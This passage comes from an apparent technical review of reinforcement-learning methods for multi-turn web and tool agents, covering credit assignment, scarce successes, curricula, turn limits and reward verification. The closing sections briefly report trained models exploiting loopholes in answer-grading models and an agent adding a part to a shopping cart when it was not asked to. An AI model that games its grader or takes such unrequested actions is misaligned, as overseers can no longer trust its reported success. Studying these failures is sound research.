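Using a critic means training another large language model. Li and colleagues had to set the critic's learning rate at five to ten times the policy's, and even slight changes to either rate could make training fail.

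Li and colleagues attribute GRPO's collapses to noisy advantages and to giving every turn the same credit. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *T²PO* that collapse remains common even when credit is assigned more finely, and they attribute it to agents that keep taking uninformative actions. If that explanation is right, better credit assignment alone will not make training stable.

### Progress towards a known answer

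TRACE applies to agents that search for answers to questions. Tao and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the starting model. After every turn, they give this copy everything the agent has found so far and measure the probability it assigns to the correct answer, which the agent never sees.

Let $\bar\ell_t$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after turn $t$. This is at most zero, and it rises towards zero as the answer becomes easier to predict. TRACE turns it into a remaining gap and credits each turn with the proportion of the gap it closed:

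$$d_t = -\bar\ell_t + 0.1, \qquad \delta_t = \log\frac{d_{t-1}}{d_t}.$$

A turn that halves the gap gets a credit of $\log 2$, about 0.69, whether the gap falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.4 to 0.2. The credits add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$, so the agent cannot raise the total by adding useless searches.

A search often only lists links, and the answer becomes more likely when the agent opens one of them. TRACE therefore averages each turn's credit with that of the next two turns:

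$$c_t = \frac{\delta_t + 0.8\,\delta_{t+1} + 0.64\,\delta_{t+2}}{2.44}.$$

Suppose early in an episode a search leaves the gap at 4, opening a page reduces it to 2, and finding a passage reduces it to 0.5. The three turns have credits of 0, 0.69 and 1.39. After averaging, the search's credit is 0.59. Each turn's final advantage is GRPO's shared value plus $0.2\,c_t$, and the last three turns that use a tool also get an extra share of the outcome.

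This weighting keeps the turn credit small. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, a failed attempt has a shared advantage of −0.58. Turn credit raises this to about −0.46 for the helpful search, so the update still discourages the search, but less strongly. Turn credit matters most when every attempt fails, because the shared advantage is then zero. The smaller model answered 7.2% of questions correctly before training, and at that rate all eight attempts will fail on at least 55% of questions.

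Tao and colleagues tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions with a fixed document collection. All the trained models used the same data, tools and outcome reward.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| GRPO, outcome only | 30.0% | 36.4% |
| GSPO, outcome only | 29.7% | 39.7% |
| GiGPO | 27.7% | 33.0% |
| TRACE | 35.6% | 42.6% |

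Ordinary GRPO produced about four-fifths of the rises from 7.2% to 35.6% and from 8.4% to 42.6%. TRACE's turn credit added the remaining 5.6 and 6.2 points. For the larger model, TRACE leads GSPO by only 2.9 points. Like GRPO, GSPO uses shared credit, but it computes probability ratios for whole sequences. Tao and colleagues trained each version in their ablations only once and advise against reading much into small differences.

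The number of future turns averaged to compute credit also matters. When Tao and colleagues averaged over too many, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 28.9%, below the 30.0% it reached without turn credit. They acknowledge a trade-off, since averaging also breaks the guarantee that credits depend only on the start and end of an episode.

TRACE also outperformed GRPO on questions that needed live search, although the agent answered them using a search service and did not operate websites. The method needs a short written answer whose probability a frozen model can measure. An order for the right shoes has no such answer, because its success depends on what is in the shop's database.

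### Rerunning the checks after every turn

ProCredit measures progress in the environment itself. If a program decides success by checking the final state, the trainer can run the same checks after every turn. Ma and colleagues define $\Phi_t$ as the share of checks that pass after turn $t$, and reward each turn with half the change in that share. An attempt's total score is $S = R + 0.5\,\Phi_T$, since no check passes at the start. The score still to be earned from turn $t$ onwards is

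$$G_t = R + 0.5\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_{t-1}).$$

The advantage of a turn has two parts, one comparing whole attempts and the other comparing turns:

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{S_i - \text{mean}(S)}{\text{std}(S)} + \big(G_{i,t} - \text{mean}(G)\big).$$

In one ProCredit example, an agent must move a wake-up alarm and switch off two others. One attempt only reads the list of alarms, another makes two of the three changes, and a third makes all three. GRPO would give the two failures the same value. ProCredit gives them scores of 0 and 0.33, against 1.5 for the success. Within the partly successful attempt, reading the list and moving the alarm each get −0.69, switching off one of the other alarms gets −0.85, and declaring the task complete too early gets −1.02.

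A useful action can get less credit than reading a list because less progress remained to be earned by then. The amount subtracted for past progress, $0.5\,\Phi_{t-1}$, is fixed before the agent acts, so it works as a baseline and cancels on average, like the supposed bias in multi-turn GRPO. For on-policy data without clipping, ProCredit's average update for a task points in nearly the same direction as GRPO's would if GRPO used the score $S$. Any benefit from crediting turns separately should come mainly from lower noise.

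Ma and colleagues ran that comparison on AppWorld, the simulated collection of apps. These are the scores on tasks with familiar apps:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with final progress in the score | ProCredit | ProCredit with a discount of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 66.3% | 65.4% | 71.5% | 68.5% |
| 9 billion parameters | 72.8% | 74.8% | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| 35 billion parameters | 75.0% | 76.4% | 78.7% | 65.1% |

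Final progress alone made little difference, while separate credit for each turn added another two to six points. This is good evidence that reducing noise helps. The benefit is smaller for the largest model, where RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that uses only outcomes, scored 78.5%.

The last column shows that discounting the reward can erase the benefit. With a discount of 0.95, the first turn of a successful ten-turn attempt gets 0.63 of the outcome reward, and the first turn of a thirty-turn attempt gets 0.23. The agent therefore learns to finish early and fails on tasks that need more steps. GiGPO uses this discount by default. Given the same progress rewards as ProCredit, it scored 57.0% with the largest model and 74.4% after Ma and colleagues removed the discount.

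ProCredit can also change the agent's goal. Suppose one strategy always passes two of three checks, while another passes all three 20% of the time and none otherwise. The first never completes the task but has an average score of 0.33, while the second averages 0.30, so training would favour the first. Ma and colleagues show that the best possible policy is unaffected if the task is solvable, but an agent that is still learning may have only strategies like these two.

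A language model can judge each turn when no program can check the state. Zhong and colleagues ask a judge whether a turn followed the instructions, used earlier information properly and made progress, and they limit the credit for any turn that breaks a rule or causes an error. Across three sets of agent tasks, their method beat GRPO by 4.1 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 9.9 points with a 9-billion-parameter model. With the smaller model, the best competing method that rewarded individual turns averaged 1.8 points less than GRPO, so rewarding turns poorly can give worse results than not rewarding them individually at all.

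### Giving the credit to random turns

The strongest challenge to turn-level credit comes from an experiment that deliberately credits the wrong turns. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same batch of attempts at retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent serves customers by looking up records and changing orders. The copies differed only in their reward or in how it was distributed. The researchers repeated this with up to five batches and scored each copy on how well its work on unseen tasks satisfied the database checks.

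| Credit used for one policy update | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Pass-or-fail reward, every turn | 0.484 |
| Graded final reward, every turn | 0.563 |
| Graded final reward, only turns with visible progress | 0.510 |
| Graded final reward, the same amounts on random turns | 0.513 |

The last row is the shuffled-credit control, which keeps the credit just as concentrated but removes the information about which turns made progress. Shuffling made no clear difference, though it should have hurt performance if accurate targeting were valuable. Both concentrated versions did worse than uniform credit.

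Zhou and colleagues attribute this to coverage. In 98% of attempts, all the visible progress came from a single turn, the final change to the database. Success required five to eight tool calls, most of them lookups that supplied the customer's details and order number without changing the database. Crediting only the final change gives the agent no reason to repeat the lookups.

This failure follows from the policy gradient, which weights each turn's update direction by the whole result instead of dividing the result among the turns. A lookup given zero credit therefore contributes nothing to the update. GiGPO, Turn-PPO and ProCredit all let later success count towards earlier turns, so this experiment does not refute them. Zhou and colleagues also tested a rule of this kind, which credits each turn with all the progress still to come. It did about as well as uniform credit and better than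 concentrated credit.

The control also doesn't prove that targeting is useless. Random placement gives each turn the same average share of the credit, so over many batches its updates would point in roughly the same direction as those from uniform credit, but with more noise. Progress-based placement would keep giving the lookups too little credit, however many batches the trainer collected. The two placements may therefore score alike after one update for different reasons, and their scores could diverge later in training. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between them is also wide, from −0.07 to +0.10.

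There is stronger evidence that concentrating credit is harmful. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on BFCL, which measures how well models call software functions over several turns. Compared with uniform credit, concentrated credit lowered success by 3.6 points when it was assigned by progress and by 3.4 points when it was assigned at random. In another test, with a different model and total credit held equal, giving credit to one turn instead of all turns lowered success by 4.8 points. Spreading the credit over the turns that visibly changed something reduced the loss to 1.7 points, and spreading it over every tool call eliminated the loss. They recommend a shuffled control for any claim that a method has found the important turns, but none of the positive results for GRAFT, TRACE or ProCredit includes one.

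### Exact values in a game, rough ones elsewhere

Zhu and colleagues tested whether better information about each step helps in FrozenLake, a grid game in which an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The grid is small enough for a program to compute the exact value of every move. Training with rewards based on these values worked better than training on the outcome alone, especially when the agent had few turns. GiGPO also helped the smaller model, as expected in a game where attempts often return to the same squares.

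No such exact values exist for BFCL, so Zhu and colleagues tried GiGPO, PPO and a language-model judge that scored every action. They conclude that GiGPO and PPO performed similarly to GRPO there, and that even a strong judge did not provide consistently useful scores. Their full-length results, which count a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds, vary a good deal:

| Task | Model | GRPO | GiGPO | PPO |
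|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 4 billion | 72.4% | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| FrozenLake | 8 billion | 78.0% | 71.5% | 85.0% |
| BFCL | 4 billion | 30.2% | 31.3% | 33.4% |
| BFCL | 8 billion | 45.0% | 43.5% | 48.0% |
| Programming with test feedback | 4 billion | 59.0% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Programming with test feedback | 8 billion | 66.5% | 58.7% | 64.8% |
| Database queries | 4 billion | 46.0% | 45.0% | 41.0% |
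| Database queries | 8 billion | 49.4% | 45.6% | 45.0% |

PPO scores about three points higher than GRPO on BFCL with both models, a slightly larger difference than "similar" suggests. GRPO scores higher than both alternatives on the programming and database tasks. Each turn in these tasks submits a complete program or query that the agent can then correct, so there may be less to gain from identifying which earlier turn mattered. PPO made its forecasts at every token here, so the results do not test the version by Li and colleagues.

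### Which methods could run in a real browser

The positive results for turn-level credit come from a simulated shop, games, document search and tool calls. None of these experiments trained an agent in a real browser, and Li and colleagues leave real-world web agents to future work. WebAgent-R1 and OpenWebRL successfully trained browser agents with uniform credit, so an agent can learn real browser tasks without turn-level credit. Neither team tested whether turn-level credit would have made learning faster or better.

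On live websites, a critic is the easiest of these methods to apply because it needs only histories and final results. However, it would have to read long histories or screenshots and handle failures, such as a CAPTCHA, that earlier pages give no sign of. A judge could also assess every turn, but for OpenWebRL's roughly 54,000 episodes, at ten turns each, that would have meant more than half a million assessments. TRACE would work only for questions whose answers the trainer already knows.

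With a replica, the trainer can inspect the site's database after every turn and run ProCredit's checks. How much this helps depends on the task. An order with separate checks for the product, colour, size and address could provide credit at several points. If the only check is whether an order exists, it can pass only at the last turn, so ProCredit gives every turn of an attempt the same credit, as GRPO does.

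## Getting enough successes to learn from

GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task. R1-Zero had such differences from the start, but a web agent may need many good turns before it gets any reward, so its first attempts at a task may all fail. Rewards for partial progress can help, but WebAgent-R1 and OpenWebRL don't use them and depend on the agent sometimes succeeding by itself.

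### How success shrinks with length

Suppose an agent gets each turn right with probability 0.8, independently of the other turns, and any mistake makes the attempt fail. It then completes a task of $T$ turns with probability $0.8^T$, and all eight attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-0.8^T)^8$.

| Turns needed | Success rate | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 4% |
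| 10 | 11% | 40% |
| 15 | 3.5% | 75% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 99% |

When all eight attempts fail, GRPO gets no learning signal from the task. Sampling more attempts helps, but it takes a lot of compute. If each turn has a 0.8 chance of success, a 15-turn task would need about 89 attempts per group, instead of eight, to bring the share of groups with no success down to 4%. Making each turn more reliable is far more effective. If the chance per turn rises to 0.9, the agent completes 21% of 15-turn tasks, and only 16% of groups of eight contain no success.

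However, an agent can recover from most mistakes on a website. The shopper in the sneaker example opened an unsuitable shoe, went back and searched again. Suppose a task needs 15 correct actions, and a wrong action only wastes one turn. If each action still has a 0.8 chance of being correct, the agent completes the task 80% of the time with 20 turns, compared with 3.5% with exactly 15. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) argues for long episodes because extra turns let an agent retry, backtrack and recover.

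However, an agent can recover only if it notices its mistake, and some mistakes, such as sending the wrong message, can't be undone. The real success rate on a task like this could be anywhere between 3.5% and 80%, so only experiments can show how scarce successes are.

### Training on full-length tasks from the start

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, worked out what scarce successes cost in a simplified model. A task has $H$ steps, and the agent gets step $j$ right with probability $q_j$ if all the earlier steps were right. It earns a reward only if every step is right, which happens with probability $s_H = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_H$. If the trainer estimates the update $\hat g$ from $N$ attempts, the ratio of signal to noise is

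$$\frac{\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - \mathbb{E}[\hat g]\|^2} = \Theta(N s_H),$$

where $\Theta$ means that the two sides grow in proportion. To keep this ratio constant, $N$ must grow like $1/s_H$, which is exponential in the number of steps. With a chance of 0.8 per step, a 15-step task needs about nine times as many attempts per update as a 5-step task, and a 30-step task about 265 times as many. The improvement available from a noiseless update also shrinks exponentially, so larger batches only partly make up for the length.

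A curriculum avoids this problem. The agent trains on the first step alone, then on the first two, and so on, adding a step only when it almost always gets the newest one right. Most attempts then reach the step it is learning, and the number of attempts per update needs to grow only in proportion to $H$. Motwani and colleagues show that a reward for every correct step has much the same effect, which supports using progress rewards like those in ProCredit.

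The proof assumes that one mistake makes the whole attempt fail, with no chance of recovery. It also assumes that each step needs one skill shared by all steps and one specific to that step, that practising early steps does not improve the skills specific to later ones, and that the agent doesn't forget what it has learned. The hardest assumption to meet on the web is that the trainer can score the task at every length. A shop that reports only whether an order was correct gives no reward for the first five turns of a 15-turn purchase. The trainer would have to write shorter tasks that let the agent practise the same opening turns, such as finding a suitable shoe without buying it.

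*H1* trained a 3-billion-parameter model on chains of grade-school maths problems, in which the answer to one problem supplies a number for the next. The model wrote its solution to a whole chain in one response and was rewarded only for the final answer. The three training methods below used equal computing power.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
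| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| Random mix of one to five | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Growing from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

As the theory predicts, training only on the longest chains did not help the model solve them. The random mix did even worse, although many of its chains were short enough for the model to solve often, so a lack of successes cannot fully explain that result.

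Assuming independent errors can also be too optimistic. The untrained model solved 82.8% of single problems, so it should have solved 68.5% of pairs if its errors were independent, but it solved only 35.1%. Carrying a result forward seems to be a separate skill. However, this evidence comes from long single-turn reasoning, and web episodes may behave differently.

### Starting from examples

A warm start makes successes more common before RL begins. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B without one, using RL alone, in a variant they call WebAgent-R1-Zero. Its success rate on WebArena-Lite began at 6.1% and finished slightly lower, whereas the warm-started version reached 33.9%. Without the warm start, the model often wrote incomplete actions, such as commands missing an argument, and rarely earned a reward. Even if every task were equally hard, a success rate of 6.1% would leave 60% of groups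 of eight attempts without a success.

OpenWebRL's base model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, did improve without a warm start. Yang and colleagues trained it with and without one and tested both agents on Online-Mind2Web. The two runs eventually reached similar training rewards, but the warm-started agent stayed about 10 points ahead on the benchmark throughout. The difference was largest on hard tasks, where RL added 22.3 points after the warm start and only 2.3 without it.

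The difference in starting models probably explains why one team's agent improved without examples and the other's did not. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking completed 32.0% of Online-Mind2Web tasks before any training, and at that rate only about 5% of groups of eight would contain no success. The 6.1% and 32.0% figures come from different tests, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. The result on hard tasks also fits this explanation, because a model that completes a third of all tasks may still fail nearly all the hard ones.

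The rewards may also have contributed. WebAgent-R1 gives every failure a reward of 0, while OpenWebRL gives a negative reward to an attempt that ends because of repeated formatting errors. OpenWebRL's agent can therefore learn to write valid actions, the skill WebAgent-R1-Zero lacked, even from a group with no successes.

Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* by training the same model on an easier and a harder set of web tasks. The easier set, MiniWoB++, has 30 tasks that take a good agent two to five turns, and the harder set, WorkArena, has 33 office tasks that take three to ten. The warm start used successful episodes from a 70-billion-parameter teacher model. The scores below are for new versions of the tasks used in training.

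| Llama-3.1-8B | MiniWoB++ | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.5% | 8.3% |
| RL only | 43.5% | 8.0% |
| Imitation only | 55.2% | 28.4% |
| Imitation, then RL | 67.2% | 35.4% |
| The teacher | 63.2% | 36.0% |

RL alone raised Llama's success rate by 14 points on MiniWoB++, where it started at 29.5%, but did not raise it on WorkArena, where it started at 8.3%. Qwen2.5-7B followed the same pattern, rising from 32.8% to 52.5% on MiniWoB++ and falling from 5.2% to 4.5% on WorkArena, although those runs used a simpler method that imitates the agent's own successes. Llama did improve with RL alone on WorkArena tasks that were absent from its training, from 4.2% to 11.5%. Even with a warm start, 14 of the 33 WorkArena tasks remained unsolved, which Vattikonda and colleagues attribute to the teacher's limits and the scarcity of rewards.

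A low starting score does not always prevent learning. *AgentGym-RL* reports gains on WebArena without a warm start, including a rise from 10% to 18% for Qwen2.5-3B, the base model for WebAgent-R1-Zero. The scores move in steps of two points, which implies about 50 test tasks, so the gain is about four tasks and could be due to chance. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain for Qwen2.5-7B, trained to operate the simulated apps in AppWorld. The model completed 2.1% of tasks before training and 31.1% after GRPO with a 50-turn limit. An average of 2% may come from a few tasks that the model completes fairly often, and RL can start by learning from those.

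### When imitation leaves less to learn

A warm start on more examples can lead to a worse agent after RL. Yang and colleagues compared warm starts of one pass over about 400 episodes, three passes over the same episodes, and three passes over 1,900 episodes. All three led to better agents than RL from the base model. The 1,900 episodes produced a fairly strong initial agent, but it soon stopped improving under RL and finished below the agent that had made three passes over the smaller set. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy imitation makes a model harder to change, but the larger set was also less carefully selected, so quantity may not be the cause.

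Wei and colleagues found a similar effect when they added long passages of reasoning to their example episodes. After the warm start, the model trained on these examples scored 24.5%, compared with 20% for the model trained on ordinary ones. But RL then added only 5.8 points to its score, bringing it to 30.3%, while the other model gained 13.9 points and reached 33.9%. The early advantage clearly did not last, but the final scores are only six test tasks apart, so the long-reasoning examples may not have produced a worse agent.

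GRPO learns only from groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures, which may explain why a higher starting score can lead to a smaller gain. Suppose two agents each complete half of their attempts. One has an even chance on every task, so 99% of its groups of eight attempts at a task contain both outcomes. The other always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, so none of its groups contain both and GRPO cannot improve it. Imitation can push an agent towards the second case by teaching it to respond the same way every time. Wei and colleagues suspect that this happened with the long-reasoning examples, whose fixed patterns may have limited what the agent tried during RL. A developer choosing between warm starts therefore needs to know how often repeated attempts at the same task have different outcomes, as well as the average score.

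### Dividing computing power between imitation and RL

Episodes from a large teacher take a lot of computing power, especially since its failed attempts use it too. The small model's own attempts take less, but it learns less reliably from them. Vattikonda and colleagues studied this trade-off by saving the model at regular intervals during imitation and starting a separate RL run from each saved version.

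On MiniWoB++ tasks absent from training, imitation alone reached its best score after about 11 exaFLOPs, or 11 billion billion calculations. A run that switched from imitation to RL matched that score with about 6 exaFLOPs, or 55% as much compute. Switching early, but after some imitation, worked best. These figures depend on how much compute the teacher uses, so a team that already has good episodes would have less reason to switch early.

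The researchers also ran 1,370 training configurations, varying ten settings at random. They then resampled these runs 1,000 times and recorded how often each value of a setting produced the best result. This makes a single lucky run less likely to mislead, but it cannot show how untried combinations would perform.

The best settings depended on how much imitation came first. Training on raw rewards worked better than subtracting the group's average from each reward when the model had no warm start, but worse when it had one. Vattikonda and colleagues suggest that the scale of the advantages interacts with the model's initial parameters. Another possible explanation is that failures in their experiments scored −1 rather than 0. With raw rewards, a group of eight failures still pushes the agent away from the actions it tried, whereas subtracting the average gives all eight an advantage of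 zero.

Heavily warm-started models did best with a discount factor of about 0.5, compared with more than 0.9 for models with little or no warm start. This result probably applies only to short tasks, because at 0.5 the first turn receives 6% of the final reward in a five-turn task and only 0.2% in a ten-turn task.

### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

A trainer can also discard groups that provide no learning signal and replace them. Yang and colleagues use a technique called dynamic sampling, which keeps sampling until each batch contains a fixed number of groups with mixed results. Replacing the other groups keeps the amount of useful data steady from one update to the next, and removing them does not change the direction of the update. When they switched dynamic sampling off, training became less stable and the agent improved more slowly. Vattikonda and colleagues found that removing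 groups without mixed results helped in most of their settings.

The cost is extra attempts. In the 15-turn example, only a quarter of groups have mixed results, so the trainer must collect about 32 attempts for every eight it keeps. If the agent completes a task with probability $p$, the chance of keeping a group of eight is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

The chance that a group of eight independent attempts includes both successes and failures is 99% for a task the agent completes half the time, 34% for one it completes 5% or 95% of the time, and 8% for one it completes 1% of the time. Dynamic sampling trains only on these mixed groups, so training concentrates on tasks that the agent can do but not reliably, and moves on to harder ones as the agent improves. However, dynamic sampling cannot produce the first success on a task that the agent always fails.

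WebRL addresses the shortage of successes by adding new tasks as training proceeds. According to Shen and colleagues, it arranges this curriculum by difficulty, which it estimates from the complexity of the written instructions. An easier version of an impossible task can supply the missing successes, much as the shorter chains did in *H1*. WebRL's score on WebArena-Lite reflects the whole system, so it does not show how much the curriculum contributed.

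Vattikonda and colleagues separately tested a simpler curriculum. It favoured tasks on which the agent's average reward was near a target value, so that the agent practised tasks it had partly mastered. This helped when RL began from the untrained model but hurt after a warm start. They think a warm-started model already handles the easy tasks, so the curriculum makes it spend too much time on hard ones. If so, a curriculum and a warm start are partly interchangeable, because both make up for the lack of early successes.

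### Short episodes first

Several teams begin training with a low turn limit and raise it later. This resembles the curriculum in *H1*, but *H1* shortens the task, whereas a turn limit only cuts off the attempt. If a purchase needs ten turns, a limit of five guarantees failure. A low limit can therefore help the agent learn only tasks that it can finish in time, but it also saves computing power that the agent would have spent on aimless turns.

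*AgentGym-RL* raises the limit on turns by a set amount after a fixed number of training steps. The idea came from experiments with a search agent. With a limit of ten turns, the agent's reward rose quickly and then collapsed, while with five turns, training was stable but the agent soon stopped improving. Raising the limit gradually gave the best final result. However, searching for documents is very different from operating a browser, and ten turns is not many for a web task.

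Its evidence from WebArena is weaker. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 26% with the growing limit. Without it, the same model scored 22% according to the paper's table but 16% according to its text. On about 50 tasks, that is a gain of either two or five successes, and either could be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues ran a larger test on live websites. They compared fixed limits of 10, 15 and 30 turns with their final recipe, which sets the limit at 15 turns for 90 rounds of training, then raises it to 30 for another 50.

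| Turn limit during RL | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.6% | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| 15 | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| 30 | 66.7% | 65.4% | 63.3% |
| 15, then 30 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |

The difference was clearest on WebVoyager, where the two-stage agent beat the 30-turn agent by 7.4 points on 595 tasks. WebVoyager has the shortest tasks of the three benchmarks, so starting with a high limit seems to have hurt most on the tasks that least needed it. The ten-turn limit did worst on the two benchmarks with longer tasks, which is consistent with it cutting off attempts that could have succeeded. The gains over a fixed limit of 15 turns were smaller, and some of them may come from the additional 50 rounds if the fixed-limit runs were shorter.

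OpenWebRL's training did not collapse with a 30-turn limit from the start, and the agent still scored 6.5 points higher on WebVoyager than before RL, so a high limit does not necessarily make training unstable. OpenWebRL's warm start may explain this stability, since the search agent in *AgentGym-RL* had no warm start.

Shen and colleagues also used a growing limit for web agents. Their limit in round $i$ is $i$ times the initial limit, up to a maximum, so an initial limit of 10 would become 20 and then 30. A 12-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 9 points higher on WebVoyager and 8 points higher on WebArena than before RL. These gains come from the RL training as a whole, not just the schedule. But according to Zhang and colleagues, Shen and colleagues found that a fixed limit of 30 led the agent to waste turns early in training and do worse than with a shorter limit.

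All these schedules require the developer to choose a maximum in advance. Elastic Horizon instead sets the limit from the agent's own successes. It records the lengths of the latest 100 successful attempts, finds the length that 90% of them do not exceed, and adds ten turns as room to explore. The limit then moves a tenth of the way towards this target:

$$K_{t+1} = 0.9\,K_t + 0.1\,(P_{90} + 10).$$

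$K_t$ is the current limit and $P_{90}$ is the length found from the successes. With a limit of 15 and a $P_{90}$ of 14, the target is 24 and the next limit is 15.9. If the limit starts too high, the same rule lowers it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on AppWorld and on BFCL, where agents call software functions. Neither involves a browser.

| Turn limit | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
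|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| Schedule from *Thinking vs. Doing* | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| Schedule from *AgentGym-RL* | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

A fixed limit of 50 turns was better than 15 on AppWorld and worse on BFCL, so no single limit suits every kind of task. In separate runs with fixed limits, performance levelled off between 30 and 60 turns on AppWorld and between 20 and 50 on BFCL, while the compute needed for each step kept rising. Elastic Horizon scored highest in every column, though by only two to three points in three of the four. It also used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step than ordinary GRPO on AppWorld.

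The rule may keep the limit too low for hard web tasks, because early successes come mostly from easy ones. No successful attempt can be longer than the current limit, so the limit can rise only because of the ten extra turns. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using a single limit for all tasks is a drawback, and that the estimate is unreliable when successes are rare. The limit stays at its starting value until enough successes accumulate, so the method does not help an agent that cannot yet complete any task.

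### The echo trap

An agent's attempts can also become less varied during training. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure called the echo trap. Early in training, the model reasons about a task in different ways. RL rewards some of these responses, the model produces them more often, and eventually it writes nearly the same text every time. The attempts then differ too little for the model to learn much from comparing them, and performance falls.

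Training showed warning signs before it collapsed. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen grid, the spread of rewards under PPO dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward did not collapse until step 90. A sudden jump in the size of the updates usually meant that the model would not recover. But a shrinking spread does not always indicate trouble, since an agent that has mastered its tasks also earns the same reward every time.

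Wang and colleagues rank tasks by how much their rewards vary between attempts and train only on those that vary most. In FrozenLake, keeping the top 75% of tasks delayed PPO's collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it. GRPO benefited less. This filter is stricter than dynamic sampling, which removes only tasks whose attempts all earn the same reward. It could backfire on the live web, because a website that blocks half of all visits at random produces highly varied rewards. The filter would select that site's tasks over those on a reliable site where the agent usually succeeds.

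The evidence for the echo trap comes mainly from small games. Wang and colleagues trained models with half a billion parameters on FrozenLake, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Bandit, a game of choosing between uncertain payouts. Bandit lasts only one turn, so multi-turn interaction cannot have caused the collapse there. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop, both PPO and GRPO improved it without collapsing. They attribute this to the model's knowledge of language and its high initial reward, which again suggests that early successes make training easier. However, GRPO did collapse on WebShop in one of the Turn-PPO experiments.

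## Deciding whether an episode succeeded

A warm start or a shorter task can produce early successes, but these help only if the trainer recognises them. The trainer can check a mathematics answer against an answer key and use a program to inspect a self-hosted website, but on somebody else's website it usually has to rely on another model to judge the episode. That model's mistakes matter more in training than in testing, because RL reinforces whatever is rewarded.

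### What an answer key, a program and a judge can miss

Exact matching may reject a correct mathematics answer written in an unexpected form, but it rarely accepts a wrong one. This protection comes from the matching program rather than the single-turn format. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines models that mark short mathematics-style answers. These models also accept some wrong responses, and the model being trained can learn to exploit those errors.

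A programmed check for a web task tests for particular facts in the site's final state or in the agent's answer. For the sneaker purchase, it might compare the product, colour and price in the shop's order database with those requested. Access to such records is an advantage. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents on computer applications, programmed checks matched human judgements on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge matched them on 95.

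A checking program tests only what its author thought to include. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested programmed checks that coding models had written for office tasks. All the checks gave full marks to a correct reference document. The researchers then changed the most important number in the documents for 38 tasks, and none of the checks failed the altered version. Of the altered documents, 25 still got full marks and the other 13 lost at most 10.7%. Hand-written checks for websites may well do better, but their authors could run the same test.

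OpenWebRL's judge receives the task, the agent's final answer, a list of its actions with the browser's feedback, and three recent screenshots. In the dentist episode, the judge correctly rejected the answer because the screenshots showed a search around Quincy instead of zip code 98011. That episode lasted only four turns, but in a thirty-turn episode, three screenshots leave out most of what the agent saw. The judge's instructions also let it accept a claim that no screenshot shows if the claim fits the rest of the evidence.

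Programs and judges can both miss harmful side effects. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose task was to compare delivery costs for a car part, but which also put the part in the shopping cart. A check of the reported costs would pass this episode. The annotators for *CUARewardBench* (2025) looked for such unintended changes even though the tasks already had scripts to check success. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged 71% of the web episodes in which experts saw a possible side effect, but only 7% of its flags were correct.

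A correct result can also come from luck. Suppose the agent buys the first shoe in the list without opening its description, and the shoe happens to be waterproof. Across many different tasks, buying blindly usually fails, so training discourages it. But an agent that practises the same task repeatedly could learn to buy the first shoe without learning to check descriptions. *ClawTrack* (2026) addresses this by keeping a successful episode as a supervised training example only if its intermediate steps also score well.

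### The audit of WebArena-Lite

Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 episodes from five sets of web tasks. They then measured the grader's precision, the share of episodes it accepted that the experts also considered successful, and its recall, the share of episodes the experts considered successful that it accepted.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
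| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |

The programmed checks mostly erred by rejecting successful episodes, while the judges mostly erred by accepting failed ones. None of the 12 judges in the study reached 70% precision, though all of them used models that are now old.

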